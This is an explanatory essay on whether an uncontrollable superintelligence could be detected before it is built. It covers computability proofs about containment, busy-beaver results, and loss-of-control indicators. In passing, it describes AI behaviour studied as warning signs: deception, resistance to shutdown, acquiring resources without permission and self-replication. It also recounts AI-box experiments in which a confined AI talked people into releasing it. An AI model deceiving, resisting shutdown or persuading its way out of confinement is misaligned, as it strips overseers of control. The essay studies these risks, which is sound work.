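# Can an uncontrollable superintelligence be detected before it is built?

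## What would have to be detected, and when

A superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's sense, is a hypothetical system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have long worried that such a system might slip out of human control without anyone seeing it coming. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues sharpened this worry in January 2021, when they argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no general procedure can decide whether a program will harm people. Their argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what algorithms can work out. A first version of the paper had been online since 2016, but the press coverage came with the journal publication.

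### The claim and its press version

The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues is mostly about containing a superintelligence, but one short passage is about recognising one. They wrote that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived", because a general test for superintelligence runs into the same mathematical limit as a general test for harm.

Charles Q. Choi, reporting on the paper for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, went further, writing that the research "quashes any hope" of detecting such an unstoppable AI when it is "on the verge of being created". His opening paragraphs circulated in reposts such as the Lifeboat Foundation's *Superintelligent AI May Be Impossible to Control; That's the Good News* (2021) and Electronic Specifier's *Good news about superintelligent AI*.

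Choi's sentence is more confident than the paper's ("any hope" instead of "may not"), refers to "unstoppable" rather than "superintelligent" machines, and places the failure on the eve of the machine's creation rather than at its arrival. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, keeps the paper's "may not even know" and does not mention the eve of creation. The claim about timing therefore seems to have originated in the magazine, perhaps from Choi's conversation with Alfonseca, whom he quotes.

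The change of timing matters most, because the proof concerns a complete program together with its complete input. A project on the verge of creating something has no complete program yet, only plans, chips and perhaps a half-trained model, and the proof doesn't cover what an observer could infer from those. Even for finished programs, *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* concedes that approximate methods can help, leaving at best "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Within weeks, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) complained in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that many popular summaries had overstated the result. In *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (2025), IEEE Spectrum ran an essay by the AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik, who propose rigorous standards for detecting the emergence of human-level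 AI, modelled on the search for intelligent life in space.

### Superintelligent and uncontrollable are different things

Choi's term "unstoppable" and the term "superintelligent" name different properties, though they are easily confused. An uncontrollable system is one that people could no longer stop, correct or confine once it was running, whatever its level of general intelligence.

A fairly narrow system might be uncontrollable. If a program were very good at breaking into computers and copying itself, but poor at nearly everything else, people would lose control of it once it spread faster than they could delete it. A superintelligence, on the other hand, might accept control. The mathematician I. J. Good allowed for this in 1965, when he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. He called it the last invention people need ever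 make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell us how to keep it under control. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints the passage.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) makes the same separation using alignment. A system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable however capable it is, but an unaligned one might also be controllable if the safety measures around it are strong enough.

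Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe it must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a fuller wording of that definition, in which regaining control must also be "either extremely costly or impossible". Apollo Research instead grades loss of control on a scale, which Uuk and colleagues summarise: "deviation" does little harm and is easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control does serious harm that people can still interrupt, and "strict" loss of control does serious harm that they can hardly interrupt. An uncontrollable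 system belongs at the strict end, unlike a model that ignores an instruction but is soon retrained.

Whether people can stop a system also depends on where it runs. The same model is easier to confine on an isolated computer than when it has administrator rights over a company's network. Testing only the model therefore leaves out part of what determines whether people can stop it. Testing only for intelligence may leave out even more, because such a test would pass a narrow program that copies itself and flag a docile superintelligence.

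The 2021 proof uses different definitions. It defines a "superintelligent machine" as a programmable machine that takes in data about the world, acts on the world according to its program's output, and can simulate a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer able to run any program. The machine doesn't have to be smarter than anyone. An ordinary computer with an internet connection nearly qualifies, except that its memory is limited. The machine is "containable" if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Keeping it switched off would prevent all harm but wouldn't count as containing it, because the strategy must allow harmless runs. A machine could therefore be uncontainable in the proof's sense even if its owners could still switch it off.

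### What makes an observation a warning

Nobody can observe a future loss of control, so a detector has to work from something that tends to come before it. Similarly, a household smoke detector reacts to particles in the air, which usually reach the ceiling well before the flames reach the bedroom.

A detector for dangerous AI can fail in two ways: it can miss a dangerous system, or it can raise a false alarm about a harmless one. With a smoke detector, for example, greater sensitivity usually means fewer missed fires but more false alarms from burnt toast. Lead time is the time between a warning signal and the point after which acting no longer helps. Whether it is long enough depends on how fast people can respond. If a smoke alarm sounds three minutes before smoke fills the stairs, an adult who needs one minute to get out has enough time, but someone who needs five does not.

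A warning signal is an observation that greatly raises the estimated probability that an uncontrollable system is near, and that comes while somebody is still able to act on it.

How informative an observation is depends on the ratio of its probability if an uncontrollable system is near to its probability if none is. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a regulator puts the odds that one is near at 1 to 99, then sees something 20 times more probable if one is near than if none is. The odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent. An observation that is equally probable in both cases doesn't change the odds, even if it looks alarming.

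In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, tries to set up warnings of this kind using a method that intelligence services apply to military threats. The method separates *indicators*, behaviours that would in theory signal trouble, from *indications*, documented cases of those behaviours. The institute lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown, and acquiring resources without permission. It then grades the situation from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 means no indicators have been seen anywhere, and level 1 means there are indications only in research settings. Levels 2 to 4 cover incidents in systems already in use, from isolated to widespread. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures do not work.

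This scale is sensible for monitoring systems already in use, but less useful for warning before a system is built. Level 5 describes the disaster itself, so it gives no advance warning, and levels 2 to 4 depend largely on incidents after deployment. Those incidents could warn about the next model, but only if it is not much more dangerous than the last. The institute does expect loss of control to emerge gradually.

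It also reports that all seven indicators have already appeared, in experiments and in deployed products, but describes loss of control itself as hypothetical. If so, the appearance of an indicator is no longer enough to distinguish a dangerous period from a safe one. Detection would have to rely on how often indicators appear, how severe they are, or which ones appear together.

It is also doubtful whether laboratory results would hold outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system copying itself without human help). Three raters judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and produced a result that would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored high on the last point. Strategic deception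 had the broadest support, with seven assessments. Only two studies examined autonomous replication, and their results conflicted.

The reviewers concluded overall that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Their verdict covers systems available up to mid-2025, which they place one generation behind the frontier, and they warn that assessments may keep lagging in this way. Even a sound assessment can therefore come too late to warn about the model now in training.

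### Three moments at which to look

How much an observer can learn about a model depends on how far along its development is. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers build a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. A training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, until the network does better on examples. The model gets its abilities from this training rather than from hand-written code.

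The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual stages of developing an AI model. Developers first collect and clean an enormous amount of text and other data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, the network learns general patterns from that data. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications. Some tests are *capability evaluations*, which check for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Developers then combine the model with other software, including filters and tools, and deploy the resulting system inside the company, outside it, or both.

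**Before training**, there is no model to examine. An observer can see plans, chip orders, building sites and the people a company hires. These signs give the longest warning, possibly many months, but the least information, because two projects with the same chips can produce quite different models. Model size is also a poorer guide to capability than it was. According to the report, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, and less from making models larger.

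**During training**, developers commonly save copies of the partly trained model's weights, called checkpoints. They can test these and halt the run if they dislike what they find. But a checkpoint is weaker than the model it will become, so a tester who finds that it cannot yet do something dangerous has to judge whether another month of training, or a round of post-training, will change that.

**After training but before release**, testers can examine the finished model directly. This is the most informative stage, but also the one with the least time left. Even then, the report describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. One reason is that the tools and software developers add later can let the model do things it could not do alone.

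Detecting the danger by the time of release may also be too late. A company can use a finished model on its own projects before any customer sees it, and outsiders know little about such use. If a system could become uncontrollable once it was running with enough access, this might happen inside the company weeks before the launch, or even during a test, because most tests involve running the model.

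On this timetable, the paper's phrase "have arrived" fits a finished model, while the magazine's "on the verge of being created" fits a model still in training or a project about to start. Training changes a model's weights step by step over weeks or months, so there is no single moment of creation, and the partly trained model can be tested for much of that time.

The press version of the claim also conflates three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a perfect detector can exist, with no misses and no false alarms for any program it is given. The computability argument bears on this question. The second is whether an imperfect detector can be useful, catching enough of the dangerous systems early enough, with no more false alarms than people will tolerate. Smoke detectors are imperfect but useful in this way, and whether anything comparable is possible for AI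 depends on evidence about how models develop and behave. The third is whether people would act on the alarm. A developer or a government can receive a correct warning and carry on, in which case the lead time runs out as it would have without a detector.

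## The argument that no test can recognise a dangerous superintelligence

People who call something impossible may mean that they can't see any way to do it, or that a proof from stated assumptions rules it out. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who admits that whenever he had called something impossible, he only meant that he saw no way to do it. Alfonseca and colleagues claim to have proved that a perfect detector is impossible. If their proof is right and applies to the machines in question, no amount of money, ingenuity or computing power will ever produce one.

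### Machines that can run any program

A proof about all possible tests needs a definition of what an algorithm can do. Alan Turing supplied one in 1936 by describing an imaginary device, now called a Turing machine. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. At every step the machine reads one square, writes a symbol, moves one square left or right, and enters a new state. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves, and which state it enters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives the example of a two-state machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever.

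A Turing machine has an infinite tape and unlimited time. Real computers have neither, so if a Turing machine cannot do a task, no computer that anyone could build can do it either. The converse is false, because some tasks that a Turing machine would eventually finish need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that any algorithm can.

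Turing then designed a *universal* machine, which treats a program as data. It reads a description of another machine and that machine's input from its tape, then follows the description step by step until it reaches the same result as the other machine would. The computer scientist David Evans (2017) remarks in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that even the processor in a microwave oven could simulate the world's most powerful supercomputer, although it would be slow and might run out of memory.

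A *decision problem* is a yes-or-no question asked about each member of a set of inputs, such as "is this number prime?" for each whole number. An algorithm solves the problem only if it finishes with the correct answer on every input. If no algorithm solves it, the problem is undecidable.

### Why no program can predict halting

The best-known undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input.

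Running a program will reveal that it stops, if it does, but a program still running after a million steps might stop at step 1,000,001. If the machine returns to exactly the same condition as before, it will run forever, because it must repeat itself from then on. But some machines run forever without ever being in the same condition twice, such as one that keeps moving right and writing zeros.

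These failures don't rule out some cleverer method. The proof deals with all methods at once by supposing that one of them works.

1. Suppose there is a program *Halts(P, D)* that always finishes. It outputs "yes" if program *P* stops on input *D*, and "no" if *P* runs for ever.
2. Use it to write a second program, *Contrary*. This takes the text of any program *P* and runs *Halts(P, P)*, to find out whether *P* would stop if it received its own text as input. If the output is "yes", *Contrary* goes into an endless loop. If the output is "no", *Contrary* stops.
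3. Run *Contrary* on its own text. If *Halts* outputs "yes", meaning that *Contrary* will stop, then *Contrary* loops for ever, so the output was wrong.
4. If *Halts* outputs "no", *Contrary* stops, so the output was wrong again.

A program can take its own text as input; a text editor, for example, can open the file that contains its own source code. Everything in *Contrary* except *Halts* is routine programming, so *Halts* must be the part that cannot exist. Turing's 1936 paper proved a closely related result, about whether a machine goes on printing figures for ever, and the halting version came later.

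The theorem doesn't stop anyone from settling particular cases. As Evans notes, a program that never jumps back to an earlier instruction always stops, and a one-line program that jumps to itself never does.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues grant the people who want to contain a superintelligence a good deal at the outset. They suppose that someone has already expressed a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, so vagueness about what counts as harm is not the obstacle. Containment then needs two functions:

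- *Harm(R, D)* takes a program *R* and its input *D*. It returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and FALSE if it would not.
- *Control(R, D)* calls *Harm* and blocks the run if the result is TRUE. Otherwise it lets the run go ahead.

*Control* is easy to write once *Harm* exists, so the question is whether *Harm* can be written. *Harm* can't run *R* in the real world to see what happens, because the test itself must not hurt anyone. The authors infer that *Harm* would have to simulate the run in isolation. Their theorem doesn't need this inference, however, because it covers any algorithm, including an AI program that inspects other AI programs.

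The proof uses a program, *HaltHarm(T, I)*, which takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I*. It first runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* stops, runs *HarmHumans()*, an explicit program that harms people in a finite time. *T* itself cannot harm anyone, because a Turing machine has a tape and no connection to the outside world. So *HaltHarm* harms people if and only if *T* stops on *I*.

Now suppose that *Harm* gave the right answer for every program and every input. We could then find out whether *T* stops on *I* by giving *Harm* the program *HaltHarm* with *(T, I)* as its input. TRUE would mean that *T* stops, and FALSE that it runs for ever. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so *Harm* cannot exist. This proves Theorem 1, which states that the harming problem is undecidable. This type of proof, called a reduction, is the usual way to show that a new problem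 is undecidable.

Such a detector would have to settle open mathematical questions to classify even some simple programs. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has found an exception, and nobody has proved that there are none. Suppose *T* checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping at the first even number that is not the sum of two primes, and the harmful part of the program then opens the floodgates of a dam. A schoolchild could follow the code, but the gates will open only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a detector that could reliably classify this program would settle the conjecture.

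The correct verdict on this one program is either TRUE or FALSE, and a mathematician may discover which. Theorem 1 rules out only a single method that gives the correct verdict on every program of this kind. The verdict also does not depend on how long the program would take to cause harm. If the first exception to Goldbach's conjecture were so large that the search would outlast the sun, the program would still count as harmful, even though the dam would be gone long before the search ended.

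Theorem 1 is about arbitrary programs, most of which are not intelligent. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence through Assumption 2, which they say is in line with Bostrom's concept. They take both the program *R* and the state of the world *D* to be arbitrarily complex, so *R* must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine and *D* must include all the inputs such a machine can run. They also assume that the language of *R* contains at least one operation that harms humans. It follows that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3), meaning that no single algorithm can solve every instance of it.

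This assumption makes the result more worrying than a theorem about contrived programs, because the result then applies even to a particular machine whose code people understand completely. If that machine can run any program it encounters and acts on the output, it might encounter the Goldbach search or any other *T* and *I*. Predicting what it would do in every possible situation is then as hard as the halting problem.

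The step from assumption to corollary has a gap. A machine might be able to run any search and to do harm, yet never do harm as a result of a search ending. Assumption 2 gives a superintelligence both abilities, but Alfonseca and colleagues don't argue separately that it would link them in this way.

### Superintelligence as a property of programs

The paper extends the result from harm to superintelligence using a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. What a program computes is the relation between its inputs and outputs, however the program is written. Counting a program's instructions is enough to find out whether it has more than a thousand, so that question is decidable. One example that Alfonseca and colleagues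 give of an undecidable question is whether a program accepts exactly one password.

The proof is much like the one for *HaltHarm*. Suppose that whether a program displays superintelligence depends only on the output it gives for each input, and that a program *Detect* could tell this for any program. A program that loops forever on every input gives no outputs, so it does not display superintelligence. Let *S* be a program that does, assuming that one is possible. To find out whether *T* stops on *I*, we can write a new program *N*. Given any input, *N* first runs *T* on *I* and throws away the result, then responds to its own input exactly as *S* would.

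If *T* stops, *N* gives the same answers as *S*, so it displays superintelligence. If *T* never stops, *N* never answers anything. Running *Detect* on *N* would therefore solve the halting problem, and so *Detect* cannot exist. Nothing in this argument is special to superintelligence. The same construction works for the ability to play chess or to compute a payroll. (For a property that the endlessly looping program does have, one applies the argument to the opposite property.)

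This is the basis for the paper's statement that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) classifies the containment result, too, as a corollary of Rice's theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly, though. They apply it to "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, but the number of states is such a property and is easy to count. The restriction to what programs compute matters for superintelligence. If *T* takes a trillion years to stop, *N* will answer its first question as well as *S* does, but a trillion years later. For the purposes of Rice's theorem, *N* is just as superintelligent as *S* because the two compute the same thing, yet hardly anyone would say that such a slow program far exceeds the best human minds. If a definition of superintelligence requires answers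 within a reasonable time, it is partly about how a program computes, and Rice's theorem in its standard form doesn't cover it.

### Restricted programs and approximate tests

Engineers can avoid undecidability through *formal verification*, in which they restrict the kinds of program and input they allow so that they can prove the software has the properties they want. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling as a safety-critical use, but they don't think this approach can help to contain a superintelligence. They argue that such a machine would run programs in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm), have powerful sensors, and take the state of the world as its input. They regard this as unavoidable if the machine is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, because problems of that size do not fit within the limits that verification imposes.

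The argument from programming languages is fairly weak, since some very simple programs written in Turing-complete languages are easy to check. The argument from inputs is stronger, because the designers of a machine meant to stop epidemics cannot list the inputs it will receive, as the designers of a train scheduler can.

After Corollary 3, Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with checking source code for errors, which is also incomputable in general. Because programmers have made progress there by accepting approximate solutions, Alfonseca and colleagues concede that a test for harm could work with a small error rate. They seem to have added this concession late, since in the 2016 version Corollary 3 is followed directly by a comparison with "busy beavers", small Turing machines that write as much as possible before they stop.

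The theorem implies that any detector that always finishes will be wrong about infinitely many cases. If it made only a finite number of mistakes, a programmer could correct them by hand and have a perfect detector, which the theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't give an error rate, though, and infinitely many cases can still be a tiny share of the total.

Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, and no such war has happened. They doubt that we can be as relaxed about a superintelligence, partly because systems that learn can change their behaviour, but they acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle this question.

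Yampolskiy thinks the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this isn't enough, because where human survival is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". By that standard, a detector that misses one dangerous system in a million fails just as one that misses half of them does, though the difference would matter a great deal to a regulator choosing between them.

### The same theorem for computer viruses

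People who defend computers against viruses have worked under a similar impossibility result since the 1980s. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposed that a procedure *D* could tell whether any program was a virus, meaning that it infects other programs. He then described a program that runs *D* on itself and infects other programs only if *D* classifies it as harmless. Either verdict is wrong, as with *Contrary*.

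Evans proves the result by a reduction with the same structure as *HaltHarm*, using a program that runs any program *P* and then infects a file. *P* might itself infect files and then run for ever, in which case a correct verdict of "virus" would not show that *P* stops. Evans therefore redirects everything *P* writes to temporary copies of the files, which are later destroyed. Alfonseca and colleagues avoid the same problem by making *T* a Turing machine with no access to the outside world.

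Cohen observed that any particular virus can still be detected. If a virus always puts 1234567 on the first line of the files it infects, a computer can refuse to run files that begin that way. An attacker can then change the line to 123456, and the defender needs a new check. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses to catch a large number of viruses, for instance by flagging events that are rare in normal use. He also warned that an attacker who knew the threshold for flagging could stay below it. People still use virus scanners even though the scanners make both kinds of error.

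So undecidability alone doesn't make a detector useless. But virus scanners have two advantages that a detector of uncontrollable AI might lack. Many scanners look for patterns from known viruses, whereas the first uncontrollable system would have no predecessors to compare it with. And when a scanner misses a virus, people can usually repair the damage and add the new pattern to the list. If a detector missed an uncontrollable system, people might have no chance to improve the detector.

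### Predicting a mind cleverer than one's own

Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) gives another argument for impossibility, one that doesn't use Turing machines. It argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. Suppose a person could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

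The argument moves too quickly from predicting a superintelligence's decisions to being as intelligent as it is. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is "in effect a universal machine". Such a person could in principle work through a superintelligence's program by hand and arrive at every decision without understanding any of them. This would take absurdly long, so Yampolskiy's conclusion may well hold for anyone who has to predict the system in time to respond, but the proof sets no time limit. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves say that it relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and doesn't rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough.

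Yampolskiy's own paper also sets out a well-known reply. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue could not say which move it would make on each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win. Someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner is in the same position. Writers on the website Arbital call this "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge. As a program becomes more intelligent, they write, we become less sure of its exact actions and "more confident of the final outcome".

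To detect an uncontrollable system, an observer needs to know whether people could still stop it, but not how it would defeat them. Recognising great intelligence also doesn't require knowing what it is for. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine full of well-designed pipes and superconducting cables. We could infer that its builders were highly intelligent without knowing the machine's purpose.

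The chess comparison makes prediction look easier than it may be. Both players know the rules, and everyone knows what Deep Blue was trying to achieve. Outside chess, a more intelligent system might use facts that people haven't discovered, just as a 20th-century army could have used weapons that nobody in the 10th century would have recognised. People also trust a grandmaster to win because of a record of past games, mostly against opponents who lost and could play again.

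## The reply that the theorem does not cover the systems people build

Critics of the 2021 theorem mostly accept its proof but question whether it applies to the systems people build. The theorem covers every possible program on every possible input, with no limit on time or memory. An inspector usually has to check only one program on a finite machine, and may have some say in how its builders design the program. Each difference makes the inspector's task easier than the one the theorem rules out, though some help much more than others.

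### One program at a time

No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but, as CSER points out, some statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can be proved. Similarly, no procedure can predict what every program will do, but a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers have proved that much larger programs, including an operating system, do what their designers specified.

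To convey how hard containment would be in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compared it with recognising busy beavers, a problem that has since served as a test of this reply. Some Turing machines with *n* states and two symbols eventually stop when started on a blank tape, and others run for ever. Among those that stop, a busy beaver is one that runs longest, and *S(n)* is the number of steps it takes. Anyone who knew *S(n)* could tell whether any of these *n*-state machines stops by running it for that many steps, because a machine still going after that will never stop. No algorithm can therefore compute *S(n)* for every *n*.

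The values for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The best five-state machine known in 2021 had been found in 1989 and stopped after 47,176,870 steps. Alfonseca and colleagues reported in 2021 that about 40 other five-state machines were believed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 1963 Tibor Radó, who invented the busy beaver game, had called even the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady, who published a solution to it 20 years later, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

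*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that *S(5)* is 47,176,870. The proof came from an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022, most of whose members have no academic post. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state machines, but a method of listing them that skips redundant cases left 181,385,789 to examine. The collaborators wrote programs called deciders that could each settle a large family of machines. The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines behaves chaotically for more than 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a loop. The proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

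Adding a sixth state makes the problem much harder. In 2021, the longest-running six-state machine known to stop took over 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. The current record, dated June 2025 on the *BB(6)* page of the bbchallenge collaboration's wiki, is far larger. Written as a tower of powers (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on), it would need so many tens that the number of tens would itself have to be written as a tower. Nobody can simulate such a run step by step, so people have to reason about these machines instead.

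They have made good progress, recently with a lot of help from AI systems. On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained undecided, counting machines with linked outcomes as one. According to bbchallenge, an early list from May 2023 had 1,458,704, but it counted linked machines separately. For seven states, 12,765,773 machines are still undecided.

It may be a long time before anyone knows whether some of the six-state machines ever stop. Settling the one known as Antihydra would require solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture. That conjecture, which is still unproven, says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Probabilistic arguments suggest that Antihydra never stops, but nobody has proved it.

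Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that a method can exist for any given number of states, but it must become more complex without limit as that number grows. They infer that a superintelligent machine, with vastly more states, would be harder to inspect than a busy beaver. The inference holds for the worst machine of each size, but not for every machine. A machine with a million states might only step right a million times and stop, whereas Antihydra has only six states.

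Antihydra also casts some doubt on CSER's claim that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle "takes deliberate effort". Nobody designed Antihydra; it turned up among the undecided six-state machines. A neural network's weights are likewise found by training rather than written by hand. But hard cases were rare among the five-state machines, where only about one in 14 million needed an individual proof.

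It may be impossible to prove whether some particular programs ever stop. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove this within ZF. *TMBR* (2026), the newsletter of the bbchallenge collaboration, describes a 372-state machine for which nobody can settle the question from the weaker axioms of Peano arithmetic. People built both machines on purpose, so they are poor guides to the programs an inspector would normally meet, but they show that examining programs one at a time doesn't guarantee a verdict.

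### When intelligence requires speed

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), the physicist Matthew Fox works out in detail the objection that Rice's theorem doesn't cover superintelligence if the definition requires speed. Fox calls any collection of Turing machines a *trait*, so "has ten states" and "is intelligent" are both traits. A trait is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a machine gives for which inputs, and *syntactic* otherwise. Fox's Theorem 3 restates Rice's theorem in these terms: any semantic trait that some machines have and others lack is undecidable.

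His Proposition 9 identifies traits that this theorem does not cover. Fox calls a trait time-bounded if every machine that has it must finish within a time limit *t(n)*, which an algorithm can compute from the input length *n*. Adding useless loops to such a machine's program doesn't change what it computes, but with enough of them the machine exceeds the time limit and loses the trait. The trait therefore depends on more than what the machine computes, which makes it syntactic.

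Fox's Conjecture 1 is that intelligence is time-bounded. If ChatGPT took a year to reply to each question, he argues, people would probably think it less intelligent, however impressive its replies. He is even more confident that superintelligence is time-bounded, because a system that outdoes people at every intellectual activity must also beat them at bullet chess, where players have only a minute or two for the whole game. If he is right, Rice's theorem doesn't show that superintelligence is undecidable, and he calls the 2021 paper's reasoning on this point flawed.

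The conclusion may be true even if the reasoning is flawed. Fox himself shows, in Proposition 4, that syntactic traits can be undecidable too. His example is the trait of having a given number of states and stopping on every input. Counting states is easy, but checking whether a machine stops on every input involves the halting problem.

A similar argument applies to superintelligence. Let *S* be a fast superintelligent program, and let *T* be any Turing machine and *I* any input, as before. We can write a new program that, given an input of *n* symbols, first runs *T* on *I* for at most *n* steps. If *T* stops within those steps, the program prints a zero; otherwise it answers as *S* would. The delay is short, so the program is nearly as fast as *S*.

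If *T* never stops, the new program is as good as *S* on every input. If *T* stops after a billion steps, the program is useless on every input of a billion symbols or more. A test that could always distinguish these cases would solve the halting problem, so requiring speed doesn't make superintelligence decidable. But the test would have to classify a program as not superintelligent because it fails on very long inputs, possibly longer than anyone could write down, and hardly anybody would care about such failures.

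Fox's criticism weakens the result about harm even less. Alfonseca and colleagues proved Theorem 1 directly from the halting problem, without using Rice's theorem. Fox agrees that containment is semantic, and therefore undecidable, if it means only that a machine's outputs harm nobody. He prefers a stricter definition, under which the machine must also leak nothing dangerous while it works. For example, a machine might write a secret on its tape, where someone watching could read it, and then erase it before giving a harmless answer.

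This stricter definition makes containment syntactic, but Fox still expects it to be undecidable. He partly bases this on five experiments in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI over text chat and persuaded the other person to release him in three. These experiments are evidence about how easily people are persuaded, which has little to do with what algorithms can decide.

### Finite machines

A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, which removes the logical obstacle. A machine with *b* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. If it receives no new input and is still running after 2ᵇ steps, it must have been in the same state twice, so it will never stop. Running it for 2ᵇ steps therefore settles whether it stops. One can also decide whether a program will do some specified harm within *t* steps by simulating those steps.

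But the number of conditions doubles with each added bit, and an ordinary phone has tens of billions of bits. Even a machine with 266 bits, about enough to store 33 letters of text, has about 10⁸⁰ conditions, roughly the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer of 2023, performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second. At one condition per operation, it would need more than 10⁴⁴ times the age of the universe to go through them all.

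A time limit helps more, because a warning need not cover harm billions of years away. But simulating a run normally takes at least as long as the run itself, and a variant of the *Contrary* argument shows that no method can always predict a program's behaviour much faster than the program runs. Suppose a program could always predict, in less than half of *t* steps, whether another program will stop within *t* steps. Someone could then write a program that runs this predictor on itself and does the opposite, with steps to spare before the limit, making the prediction wrong.

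Shortcuts exist for many particular programs, as the deciders for five-state machines show. An inspector with a faster computer could also run a simulation that stays ahead of the real system. This is less promising for the most capable AI systems, because their developers already use some of the world's largest computers.

Each simulation also covers only one input. Even if users could type only lower-case letters and spaces, they could send about 10¹⁴³ different 100-character messages. Once a system is in use, its inputs depend partly on what it has already done, so the inspector has to simulate its surroundings too, including the people in them.

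### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

The theorem rules out a test that always answers correctly, but it allows one that passes a program only after proving it safe and rejects everything else. If its proofs are sound, such a verifier never passes a dangerous system, and its only errors are false alarms. A verifier that rejects every program would also satisfy this, so a verifier's usefulness depends on how many harmless systems it can pass.

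Most of the deciders that Blanchard and colleagues used prove things in this one-sided way. To show that a machine never stops, a decider looks for a set of conditions that contains the machine's starting condition but none in which it stops. Every step from a condition in the set must also lead to a condition in the set. Finding such a set proves that the machine runs for ever.

For the machine that keeps moving right and writing zeros, the decider can use the set of all conditions in which the machine reads a blank square and everything to the right is blank too. The machine starts in one of these conditions, each step from one leads to another, and it stops in none of them. These checks prove, without a simulation, that the machine runs forever. The set can include conditions that the machine never reaches, so the decider doesn't have to work out exactly what the machine will do. If it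 finds no suitable set, it gives no verdict and another decider has to try. For a safety test, the set would have to exclude conditions in which the system does harm.

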